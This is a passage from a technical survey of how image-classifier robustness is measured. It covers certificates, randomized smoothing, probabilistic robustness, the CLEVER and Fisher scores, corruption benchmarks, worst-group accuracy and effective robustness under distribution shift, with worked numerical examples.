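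Muthukumar and colleagues also used PD to re-evaluate six ImageNet models from RobustBench at ε = 16/255, four times the usual limit. They allowed only changes that were small in both the ℓ∞ and the PD sense. The leading model's robust accuracy rose from 25% to 32%. The last-place model, XCiT-L12, rose from 4% to 17% and overtook a model that went from 5% to 13%. The rise alone doesn't show that PD removed the right changes, because shrinking the allowed set cannot lower robust accuracy. The new ranking is also provisional, because they ran AutoAttack on the ℓ∞ ball and then projected its results into the smaller set, instead of searching that set directly. As they acknowledge, attacks designed for PD would probably give lower figures, and those attacks might not affect all six models equally.

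## Guarantees, failure probabilities and scores computed without an attack

Showing that a model is robust at a particular input, which no failed attack can do, takes a certificate, a guarantee that the model's label stays the same under every change up to a stated perturbation size. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that have such a guarantee and that the model also labels correctly. It never exceeds robust accuracy, so together with an attack it gives a range:

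certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

If a proof method certifies 60 of 100 test images and an attack makes the model fail on another 25, robust accuracy is between 60% and 75%, and the other 15 images are undecided. A better proof method might certify some of them, and a better attack might make the model fail on others. The width of the range doesn't show whether the proof method or the attack is too weak.

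Certificates usually assume nothing about what the attacker knows, so they hold whether the attacker has the weights or can only send queries. However, a certificate covers only the kind of input change it was computed for. The online guide *Threat Models in Neural Network Verification* warns that a proof of ℓ∞ robustness gives a false sense of security if the real threat is rotated images.

### Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant

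The simplest certificate compares the correct label's lead with the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink. Let g(x) be the margin over one rival label, meaning the correct label's score minus the rival's. A Lipschitz constant L is a limit on how fast g can change:

|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ L · ‖δ‖

After a change δ, the margin is at least g(x) − L · ‖δ‖. This stays positive, and the rival stays behind, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than g(x)/L. Repeating the calculation for every rival j and taking the smallest result gives

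certified radius = minimum over j of gⱼ(x) / Lⱼ

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* for changes measured in any ℓp norm with p of at least 1. The best value of L is the largest gradient norm of g in the region. When the change is limited in the ℓp norm, the gradient is measured in the ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 (*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, 2026). ℓ∞ therefore pairs with ℓ1, and ℓ2 with itself.

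For the 100-input classifier, the margin is the score of 0.5 and the gradient is the list of weights, each 0.1, at every point.

| Norm of the change | Size of the gradient | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 100 × 0.1 = 10 | 0.5 / 10 = 0.05 |
| ℓ2 | √(100 × 0.1²) = 1 | 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 |

All three radii are exact because the gradient never changes. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the input, and its largest value is hard to find. Multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change gives an upper bound, but that bound can be far too high. Suppose one layer triples only the first of two numbers and the next layer triples only the second. The bound is 9, but no change grows by more than a factor of 3, so the certified radius is a third of what it could be. This error compounds when a network has dozens of layers.

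A local Lipschitz constant, which covers only inputs within some distance R of x, is usually much smaller than the global one. A radius certified with it can't exceed R, because the gradient may be larger beyond that distance. Computing a local constant exactly is intractable for general networks.

### Formal verification

Formal verification tries to prove that no allowed change to an input alters its label. An exact verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time. A conservative verifier either certifies the input or returns no answer, and it sometimes returns no answer for a robust input.

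Many conservative verifiers work by bound propagation. They start with the range of values the attacker can give each input feature, then bound the values in each layer in turn, through to the output. If the lower bound on the correct label's margin over each other label is above zero, they certify the input.

Suppose a network has one input, x = 1, and two hidden units. The first unit outputs max(0, x) and the second outputs max(0, x − 0.3). The margin is the first output minus the second, which is 0.3 for every x above 0.3.

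| Allowed change to x | First unit | Second unit | Lowest margin by bound propagation | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 | 0.3 |

The verifier issues a certificate with a limit of 0.1 but fails with 0.5, although the margin is constant. It fails because the calculation pairs the lowest value of the first unit with the highest value of the second, and no single x produces both. Methods that use more computation carry formulas in terms of the inputs from layer to layer, which preserves some of the relationships between units.

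Exact verifiers avoid the looseness, but the problem they solve is NP-complete for networks built from such units, as *PROVEN* (2018) notes, so their worst-case time is likely to grow very rapidly with network size. In 2018 exact verification could take hours for one input to a network of a few hundred units. Bound propagation suits the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, whose allowed sets are convex, but not ℓ0. An ℓ0 attacker who may change ten of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image can choose them in about 3 × 10²³ ways.

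Training can make a network easier to verify, but doing so often lowers clean accuracy. One example is the RobustBench model whose certified accuracy nearly equals its accuracy under attack.

### Randomised smoothing, step by step

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, took a different route, which treats the network as a black box and so works at any size. They start with an ordinary classifier, the base model, and build a second one from it. The smoothed model's label for an image is the one that the base model gives most often when random Gaussian noise is added to the image. To certify an image:

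1. Choose a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the noise in each colour value.
2. Run 100 noisy copies of the image through the base model, and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
3. Run 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
4. From the count, compute a lower limit p on the label's true probability, at 99.9% confidence.
5. If p is above one half, certify the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p) in the ℓ2 norm. Otherwise abstain.

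A normal variable has probability p of falling less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5, a label whose probability is at least 0.9 has a certified radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof bounds how far a shift can lower the share of noisy copies that the base model labels correctly. An attacker who moves the image by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The evaluator knows only that the base model gives the right label to at least 90% of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues showed that, of all the base models consistent with this, the worst has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, 1.28 standard deviations from the image. For that model, a shift of 0.32 lowers the share from 90% to 74%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the smoothed label can change. The largest radius that the evaluator can certify from the probability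 alone is therefore 0.64.

For a linear classifier, the certificate is exact. Noise with σ = 0.5 on every input gives the 100-input classifier's score a standard deviation of 0.5. The score of 0.5 is one standard deviation above zero, so the classifier gives the correct label under noise with probability 84%. Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which equals the true ℓ2 distance in the earlier table.

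### What smoothing certifies

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model. A developer who certifies the smoothed model but deploys the base model has no guarantee, and the base model may still be fragile.

It is also an ℓ2 guarantee, which implies only a weak ℓ∞ guarantee. If an attacker changes all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers changes of up to 0.64/√3072 per value, or about 3/255 of the brightness range. Covering the standard ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, a radius of 0.64 covers less than half of one brightness step per value.

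The confidence level applies to each image separately. At 99.9%, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius, so up to ten wrong certificates among 10,000 images would be unsurprising.

The number of draws limits the radius as well. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower limit on its probability is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ. With σ = 0.5 no image can have a certified radius above 1.9, however robust the model is there. More noise raises this ceiling but destroys detail in the image. Cohen and colleagues measured the trade-off on 500 ImageNet pictures, with base models trained on noisy images:

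| ℓ2 radius | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of the smoothed model with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

These 2019 results have a standard error of up to two percentage points. With them, smoothing became the first method to give useful certificates on full-size ImageNet images, but they shouldn't serve as a benchmark for newer models.

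Certifying an ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, so a deployed system would use fewer draws. The system abstains when the vote is too close. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed model abstained on 12% of pictures at 100 draws and on 1% at 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker inside the certified radius can make the system abstain much more often by pushing the top label's probability to just over one half. Frequent abstention is also a failure for a system that has to give an answer.

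### Probabilistic robustness

A certificate rules out every damaging change. If the changes are random, a small chance of error may be acceptable, and the relevant measure is the failure probability:

failure probability at x = probability that the label of x + δ is wrong, with δ drawn from a stated noise distribution

Probabilistic robustness is one minus the failure probability. The exact definition varies between papers, and so do the results. *RoMA* (2021) counts a random change as a failure only if the wrong label has a confidence above some threshold. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) defines a single probability for the whole model, using random pairs of nearby inputs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measure how often noise changes the model's label, whether or not that label was correct.

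An average failure probability can hide large differences between images. If the average over 1,000 images is 1%, every image may fail 1% of the time, or ten images may always fail and the rest never. An evaluator who needs every input to be reliable should report the share of images whose failure probability is below a tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.1%, that share is zero in the first case and 99% in the second.

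*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) observes that estimating the failure probability is simple because the evaluator doesn't need to find the nearest damaging input. The evaluator draws n random changes and divides the number of errors by n. Rare failures take many draws to detect, because if the true failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure probability of p or more at confidence 1 − α, the evaluator needs about ln(1/α)/p draws with no failures.

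| Failure probability to rule out | Draws needed at 95% confidence | Draws needed at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,900 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6.9 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 6.9 billion |

These numbers are for one image. At the speed of the ImageNet certificates above, three million draws would take 55 minutes. Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more draws than ruling it out. Estimating a one-in-a-million rate with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures, and so about 100 million draws. If only the average over many images matters, each draw can use a different image, which makes the amount of computation manageable again. More efficient sampling also reduces the computation, but Cohen and colleagues declined to use one such technique because it appeared to lack a formal guarantee.

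Probabilistic robustness is the right target when nobody chooses the change to the input and the evaluator knows its distribution, as with a sensor whose noise the manufacturer has measured. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) seeks to certify that the probability of misclassification stays below a small permitted level, because requiring certainty is often too strict for random inputs. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), learning to resist most changes also needs no more examples than ordinary learning, whereas learning to resist all of them can need arbitrarily many.

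*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of training methods, goes further and calls the probabilistic view arguably more relevant to real applications than the adversarial one. Which view is more relevant depends on the application. The 100-input classifier has about a 2 in 10¹⁹ chance of failing under coin-toss changes of 0.06, but it always fails under adversarial changes of the same size.

The choice of distribution matters even without an adversary. For example, noise that is independent across pixels poorly models a camera that makes every pixel slightly too dark. Benchmarks of blurred or foggy images cover some of the changes that independent noise leaves out.

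### Random directions and the √d relation

How much larger does a random change have to be than an adversarial one? Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the earlier √d result from linear classifiers to nonlinear ones. If the decision boundary is nearly flat, then

distance to the boundary in a random direction ≈ √d × shortest distance to the boundary

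Both distances are in the ℓ2 norm, and d is the number of inputs. For the 100-input classifier, the shortest distance to the boundary is 0.5, along the weight vector, which has length 1. A random direction is almost perpendicular to that vector, so moving one unit along it typically changes the score by only 1/√100 = 0.1. Reaching the boundary therefore takes about 0.5/0.1 = 5 units, which is √100 times the shortest distance. This ratio varies a good deal between random directions, so √d gives only its order of magnitude. For ImageNet pictures, √d is close to 400.

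An attacker with only partial control over the perturbation can avoid most of this handicap. If the attacker can search a random subspace with m dimensions, the factor falls to √(d/m). When m is 1% of d, the attacker needs a perturbation ten times as long as the shortest adversarial one, which may still be hard to see.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. For subspaces with 1% to 100% of the input dimensions, the average distance was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction, which strongly supports the formula at these sizes. They didn't tabulate results for single random directions, where the theory requires a much flatter boundary. For nonlinear classifiers, the permitted curvature is proportional to m/d, and their plots of real boundaries suggested that the condition held when m was about a thousandth of d. The factor of √d is therefore an extrapolation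 for a single direction in a large image.

### CLEVER, an estimate of the Lipschitz certificate

The margin-over-Lipschitz radius would be a convenient score for any network if someone could supply the local Lipschitz constant. CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), which Weng and colleagues introduced in their 2018 paper, estimates the constant from a sample. For one image and one rival label:

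1. Pick 1,024 random points within a distance R of the image. They used R = 5.
2. At each point, compute the size of the margin's gradient, and keep the largest of the 1,024.
3. Repeat this 500 times, to get 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This is a standard distribution for the largest values in samples that have an upper limit, and the fitted upper limit is the estimate of L.
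5. Divide the margin at the original image by this estimate, and cap the result at R.

If the margin is 2 and the estimated limit L is 8, the CLEVER score is 0.25. The fitting step is needed because the largest gradient in a sample is usually smaller than the largest in the region. If the estimate of L is too low, the radius is too large, and the network appears more robust than it is.

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER scores with the results of the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image. A certified radius cannot exceed the size of a successful attack. In the ℓ2 norm, the CLEVER score exceeded it for at most 4% of images on two ImageNet networks but for 15% to 25% on a third, Inception-v3. They describe the differences there as fairly small. For a small CIFAR-10 network, however, when the target was the most likely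 wrong label, the average score was 0.599, more than twice the attack's average distance of 0.262.

CLEVER and the attack also ranked the ImageNet networks differently. With a random target label, ResNet-50 had the largest attack distance, 0.647, but the lowest CLEVER score, 0.299. The attack distance may be too high, and the score may be too high or too low, so the comparison doesn't show which ranking is right.

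Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, raised the basic objection that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample is a fragile network with every input rounded to one of 256 levels before the network receives it. The rounding barely affects the images, but it makes the output constant between steps, with a jump at each step. A random point almost never lands exactly on a jump, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. CLEVER's theory does not cover this function, because a function with such jumps has no Lipschitz constant. The theory does apply if each jump is replaced with a very steep ramp, but the sampled points still miss the ramps nearly every time.

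Goodfellow also argued that rounding in computers creates such steps unintentionally, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. He acknowledged that users may get reasonable estimates if they know what causes the missing gradients and remove it.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that they intend the score for designers who know how their own network works. These designers can compute gradients as if the rounding step passed its input through unchanged, as attackers also do. Weng, Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two masking steps, coarse rounding of the colours and JPEG compression. With the most likely wrong label as the target, the average score was 0.142 for the original network, 0.102 with rounding and 0.115 with compression, so masking didn't inflate the score. They added that CLEVER uses the network's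 raw outputs, which avoids the rounding of probabilities, and samples many points, which should help it escape a small masked region.

The reply deals only with masking that the evaluator knows about, so a CLEVER score still needs the same investigation as an adaptive attack. The score also remains an estimate rather than a guarantee, and a high score can't count towards certified accuracy. A low score next to a large attack distance is a useful hint that a stronger attack may exist.

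### The Fisher-information measure

In June 2026 Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, proposed a score based on the model's probabilities instead of its margins. If pₖ(x) is the probability of label k, the Fisher information matrix at x is

F(x) = sum over k of pₖ(x) · ∇log pₖ(x) · ∇log pₖ(x)ᵀ

For a small change δ, ½ δᵀF(x)δ approximates how far the probabilities move in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix F(x), λ, gives the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. Zhang and colleagues summarise a model by averaging over test images either λ, where higher means more fragile, or 1/λ, where higher means more robust.

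They regard this formula's dependence on the model's confidence as an advantage over plain gradients, but it is also a weakness. If the 100-input classifier converts its score s to a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), then λ is p(1 − p) times the squared length of the weight vector. At a score of 0.5, λ is 0.24. Multiplying all the weights by 10 raises it to 0.66, and multiplying them by 100 lowers it to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. Neither change moves the decision boundary, so the true robustness is the same in all three cases. CLEVER doesn't have this particular problem, because the margin and its gradient grow by the same factor.

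For validation, Zhang and colleagues used 500 samples and two attacks of 20 steps each, CW and PGD, with PGD limited to 8/255. They compared four well-known architectures on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Average λ | Average 1/λ | CW success rate | PGD success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
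| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

The average of 1/λ ranks the four networks in the same order as the CW attack. The average of λ swaps ResNet18 and ViT-B-16, and neither average matches the order under PGD. A random ranking of four networks has a 1 in 24 chance of matching a given one, so one match among several comparisons is weak evidence. The average of 1/λ for VGG16 is also suspiciously large, and a few very confident predictions, with λ near zero, can dominate such an average.

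The PGD results are arguably the more informative ones, because a real attacker can use a method that the developer didn't train against. Zhang and colleagues discount them because training and testing used different attacks. In another test, they trained ResNet18 against CW. The average λ fell by 66% and the CW success rate by 68%, but PGD still succeeded on 87% of images. Someone who relied on λ would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

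Zhang and colleagues also report correlations of 0.80 to 0.90, image by image, between 1/λ and a robustness score based on the Lipschitz constant. Both come from the same gradients, so they would tend to agree even where the gradients are misleading. Comparing λ with PGD or CW has a milder form of the same problem, since masked gradients can make both the score and the attack overstate the model's robustness. A more demanding test would cover dozens of defended models and compare λ with attacks that don't use gradients, such as Square Attack, and with certified radii where they exist. Zhang and colleagues leave the leading RobustBench models to future work and present λ as a diagnostic tool to use alongside attacks. On ResNet18 with CIFAR-100, computing the average λ took about three times as long as running PGD.

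## Measuring accuracy under distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, with no adversary choosing individual inputs. To measure robustness to a shift, evaluators collect or simulate data from the new conditions and count the model's errors. They don't have to search for the worst change to each input, so gradient masking can't mislead them. But the test data may not resemble the conditions in which someone will use the model, and a model that does better on shifted data may simply be more accurate on all data.

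### Synthetic corruptions

The easiest way to get shifted data is to corrupt images that already have labels. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as pixelation. They ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because that would make a network appear more robust to unfamiliar corruptions than it is. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning.

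Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, hides an object more than a change of brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's error rates by those of AlexNet, an early deep network. If E(s, c) is the error rate under corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(c) = sum over s of E(s, c) / sum over s of AlexNet's E(s, c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. The relative version counts only the increase over the error rate on clean images:

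relative CE(c) = sum over s of [E(s, c) − clean error] / the same sum for AlexNet

Lower is better for both, and AlexNet scores 100% on both by definition. The two can rank models differently, even with a single corruption at a single severity:

| Model | Clean error | Error on corrupted images | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
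| A | 30% | 60% | 60/80 = 75% | 30/40 = 75% |
| B | 10% | 52% | 52/80 = 65% | 42/40 = 105% |

Model B makes fewer mistakes than A on the corrupted images, but its error rate rises by 42 points and A's by only 30.

Real networks show the same reversal. ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9%, an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%, so it does better than AlexNet on mCE but worse on relative mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the improvement on corrupted images from AlexNet to ResNet-50 came from better accuracy in general. One exception is DenseNet-121, whose clean error of 25.6% is slightly higher than ResNet-50's, but whose mCE (73.4%) and relative mCE (92.8%) are lower.

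Someone who will run a model on corrupted images should care about how many mistakes it makes on them, and mCE measures this more closely than relative mCE does. Relative mCE is misleading on its own. A model that guesses at random among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time with or without fog, so its relative mCE is zero, which looks like a perfect score.

Using AlexNet as the baseline also affects mCE, because an extra mistake counts for more on corruptions that AlexNet handles well. If AlexNet's error is 40% on one corruption and 80% on another, ten more points of error add 25 points to the corruption error on the first and 12.5 on the second. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports mCE alongside the plain average error, which avoids this weighting, and notes that research groups have used slightly different versions of ImageNet-C. Published figures may therefore not be comparable.

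Weighting all 15 corruptions equally seldom matches real use. ResNet-50's corruption error ranges from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur. For an outdoor camera, the separate figures for fog, snow and frost are more useful than the mean. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) lists later benchmarks with other distortions, including ImageNet-3DCC, which uses a scene's three-dimensional geometry to make blur and fog more realistic. Testing on one of these benchmarks helps show whether a model has improved only on the original 15.

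Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured stability, using sequences of images that change slightly from frame to frame. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames on which the predicted label changes. ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6% when an image was gradually rescaled. This measure ignores the correct label, so a model that gives the same wrong answer throughout gets a perfect score. It is also a poor guide to whether a model resists attacks. Adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already broken, cut the average flip probability by 41% in relative terms on a smaller version of the benchmark.

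### Natural shifts

A natural shift uses unmodified data from a different source. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, and Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, describe the most common test sets:

| Test set | How it differs from the training data |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by following the original ImageNet procedure |
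| ObjectNet | Everyday objects with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 classes |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified |
| iWildCam | Wildlife photographs from other camera locations |
| FMoW | Satellite images from other years and regions |
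| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from another hospital |

Models lose accuracy even on a new test set collected by carefully repeating the original procedure. Fang and colleagues report that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on one such set, ImageNetV2. People do about equally well on the original and new sets, so the new photographs aren't simply harder to recognise.

ImageNet-A needs separate treatment because its collectors kept only images that one network got wrong. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), models with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among models with higher clean accuracy, each extra point of clean accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A low score may therefore mean that a model resembles the network used to filter the images,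 and a rapid rise in scores may overstate progress on other shifts.

Natural test sets are more realistic than synthetic ones but harder to interpret. Researchers can't set the severity of the shift, and several things usually change together, so they can't tell from a drop in accuracy what caused it.

### Worst-group accuracy

Sometimes the kinds of input stay the same and only their proportions change. CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, contains few blond men. A network that learns to recognise blond hair partly from signs that the person is a woman does well on average and badly on blond men. If blond men become more common, its accuracy falls. The usual measure for this threat is the worst-group accuracy:

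worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups g of accuracy on group g

Suppose a model is right on 95% of a common group and 40% of a rare one. If the common group makes up 95% of the data, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 40% = 92.25%. If the groups are the same size, accuracy is 67.5%, and if only the rare group remains, it is 40%. Accuracy on any mix is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't fall below the lowest group accuracy.

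That lower limit holds only if the data within each group stay the same. If the groups are hospitals and one starts to see sicker patients, accuracy at that hospital can change. The limit also doesn't cover groups missing from the test. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports that a standard classifier of tissue slides had 95.2% accuracy on slides from hospitals in its training data and 78.3% on slides from a new hospital.

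Li and colleagues compared standard classifiers with generative ones. A generative classifier learns what the inputs of each class look like, then picks the class under which a new input is most probable. Their datasets included Waterbirds, which places land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds, and CivilComments, which contains online comments, some of them toxic.

| Dataset | Standard: ordinary accuracy | Standard: worst group | Generative: ordinary accuracy | Generative: worst group |
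|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

On Waterbirds, the generative classifier is more accurate both overall and on the worst group. On CivilComments, it makes more than twice as many mistakes overall but fewer on the worst group, so it is the better choice there only if the mix of comments may change a lot, or if a high error rate for one group of people is unacceptable in itself.

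Worst-group accuracy needs group labels, and the worst group is often small. In the version of CelebA that Yu and colleagues use, the worst group has 180 test images. At 50% accuracy the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so a gain of three or four points may be due to chance. With many small groups, the lowest measured accuracy also tends to underestimate the true worst-group accuracy, because the minimum tends to select a group that scored below its true accuracy by chance.

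### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The 90% model is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but it lost 14 points and the 80% model lost only five. Taori and colleagues would call the 80% model more robust. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they define effective robustness as

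ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is clean accuracy, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted data, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with clean accuracy x typically reach. β comes from fitting a straight line to the clean and shifted accuracies of many ordinary models, after converting each accuracy p to its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose the fitted line halves the odds of a correct answer. An accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, or 66.7%. An accuracy of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%.

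| Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Baseline prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 66.7% | +8.3 points |
| 90% | 76% | 81.8% | −5.8 points |

These values depend on the baseline. If the baseline rose by less than one point between clean accuracies of 80% and 90%, the 90% model would have the higher value.

A training method can raise effective robustness just by lowering clean accuracy, so Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness. If f′ is the version of model f trained with the new method, its relative robustness is

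τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

If a method turned the 90% model into the 80% model, effective robustness would rise by about 14 points, but relative robustness would be −1 point because the model would be slightly less accurate on the shifted data the method was meant to help with. Taori and colleagues therefore want both numbers to be positive.

A model can also improve greatly under shift without any effective robustness. On Waterbirds, the generative classifiers had 47 points higher worst-group accuracy than the standard ones, but they lay on the same trend because their ordinary accuracy was higher too. Comparing acc₂ directly is better for choosing between finished models. Effective robustness is mainly useful to researchers who want to know whether a method does more than raise accuracy in general.

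Readers of recent papers have to check which formula "effective robustness" refers to. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, uses the term for the ratio acc₂/acc₁ and notes that this conflicts with the older definition. On the baseline above, ordinary models with clean accuracies of 80% and 90% have ratios of 0.83 and 0.91, although ρ is zero for both. The two definitions rank models with equal clean accuracy in the same order, but can rank other models differently. In Ponnock's experiments with image classifiers, the ratio rose with longer training, while effective robustness in the original sense fell.

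### What the 2020 study found

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They fitted the baseline to 78 ordinary models, and the fit was close. The r² value, the share of the variation between models that the baseline accounts for, was 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 on two sets of video frames. The fit was looser on the last set, probably because its classes match ImageNet's poorly.

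Models that resisted synthetic changes mostly didn't resist natural ones. Among the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Robustness to some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, was a better predictor than average robustness across all corruptions. However, models trained on brightness changes or blur had no substantial effective robustness to new datasets.

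Adversarial training had its clearest effect on video. For each clip, Taori and colleagues scored a model on its worst frame among 20 similar ones. This is a small worst-case search, so adversarial training should help. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, one of the two video sets, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But among ResNet-50 models, their average relative robustness was −8.5 points, meaning they were less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary network. They beat the baseline only because their clean accuracy had fallen further than their worst-frame accuracy.

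This result doesn't hold for every natural shift. On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained network had positive effective robustness (22.7 points) and positive relative robustness (5.7 points), an improvement that testing only on photographs would not have shown.

Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only thing that helped across several natural shifts, and even that was unreliable. Three of the most accurate models trained on extra data had effective robustness of 1.1 to 2.1 points, while a network trained on 300 million images had −0.23. Size alone didn't seem to matter, since when Taori and colleagues trained on random subsets of ImageNet, as small as 1/32 of the images, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same.

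These results are for models from 2020. CLIP, released in 2021 and trained on 400 million images with text from the web, loses only about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2.

### How the baseline changes the result

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so Fang and colleagues ran experiments to find which differences made it robust. They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet training images, and trained one model on the captions and another on the usual class labels. Both models stayed roughly on the line for ordinary ImageNet models. Only changing the training images produced large gains in robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that more diverse training images caused almost all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions helped only indirectly, by making such images easy to collect.

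That raises a problem with the baseline. ImageNet test images resemble the training data of ImageNet models but not those of CLIP. Suppose one model trained on source P and another on source Q:

| Training source | Accuracy on P's test set | Accuracy on Q's test set | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Q | 60% | 80% | 60% |

The model trained on P and the model trained on Q have the same accuracy on the shifted data. The model trained on Q appears more robust when P's test set is the reference, because it scores 20 points lower on that set and so has a smaller drop in accuracy. The ranking reverses when Q's test set is the reference.

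Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found this reversal in real models trained on ImageNet and on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. They proposed a baseline that uses accuracy on both sources. If x and y are the two accuracies,

log odds of β(x, y) = w₁ · (log odds of x) + w₂ · (log odds of y) + b

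where a fit to many models determines w₁, w₂ and b. They applied this to models trained on ImageNet, on LAION (image–text pairs from the web), and on mixtures of the two. Averaged over four natural shifts, effective robustness almost vanished:

| Training data | ImageNet as the only reference | ImageNet and LAION as references |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −5.05 points | −0.02 points |
| LAION | +5.96 points | 0.00 points |
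| Mixtures of both | +3.32 points | +0.16 points |

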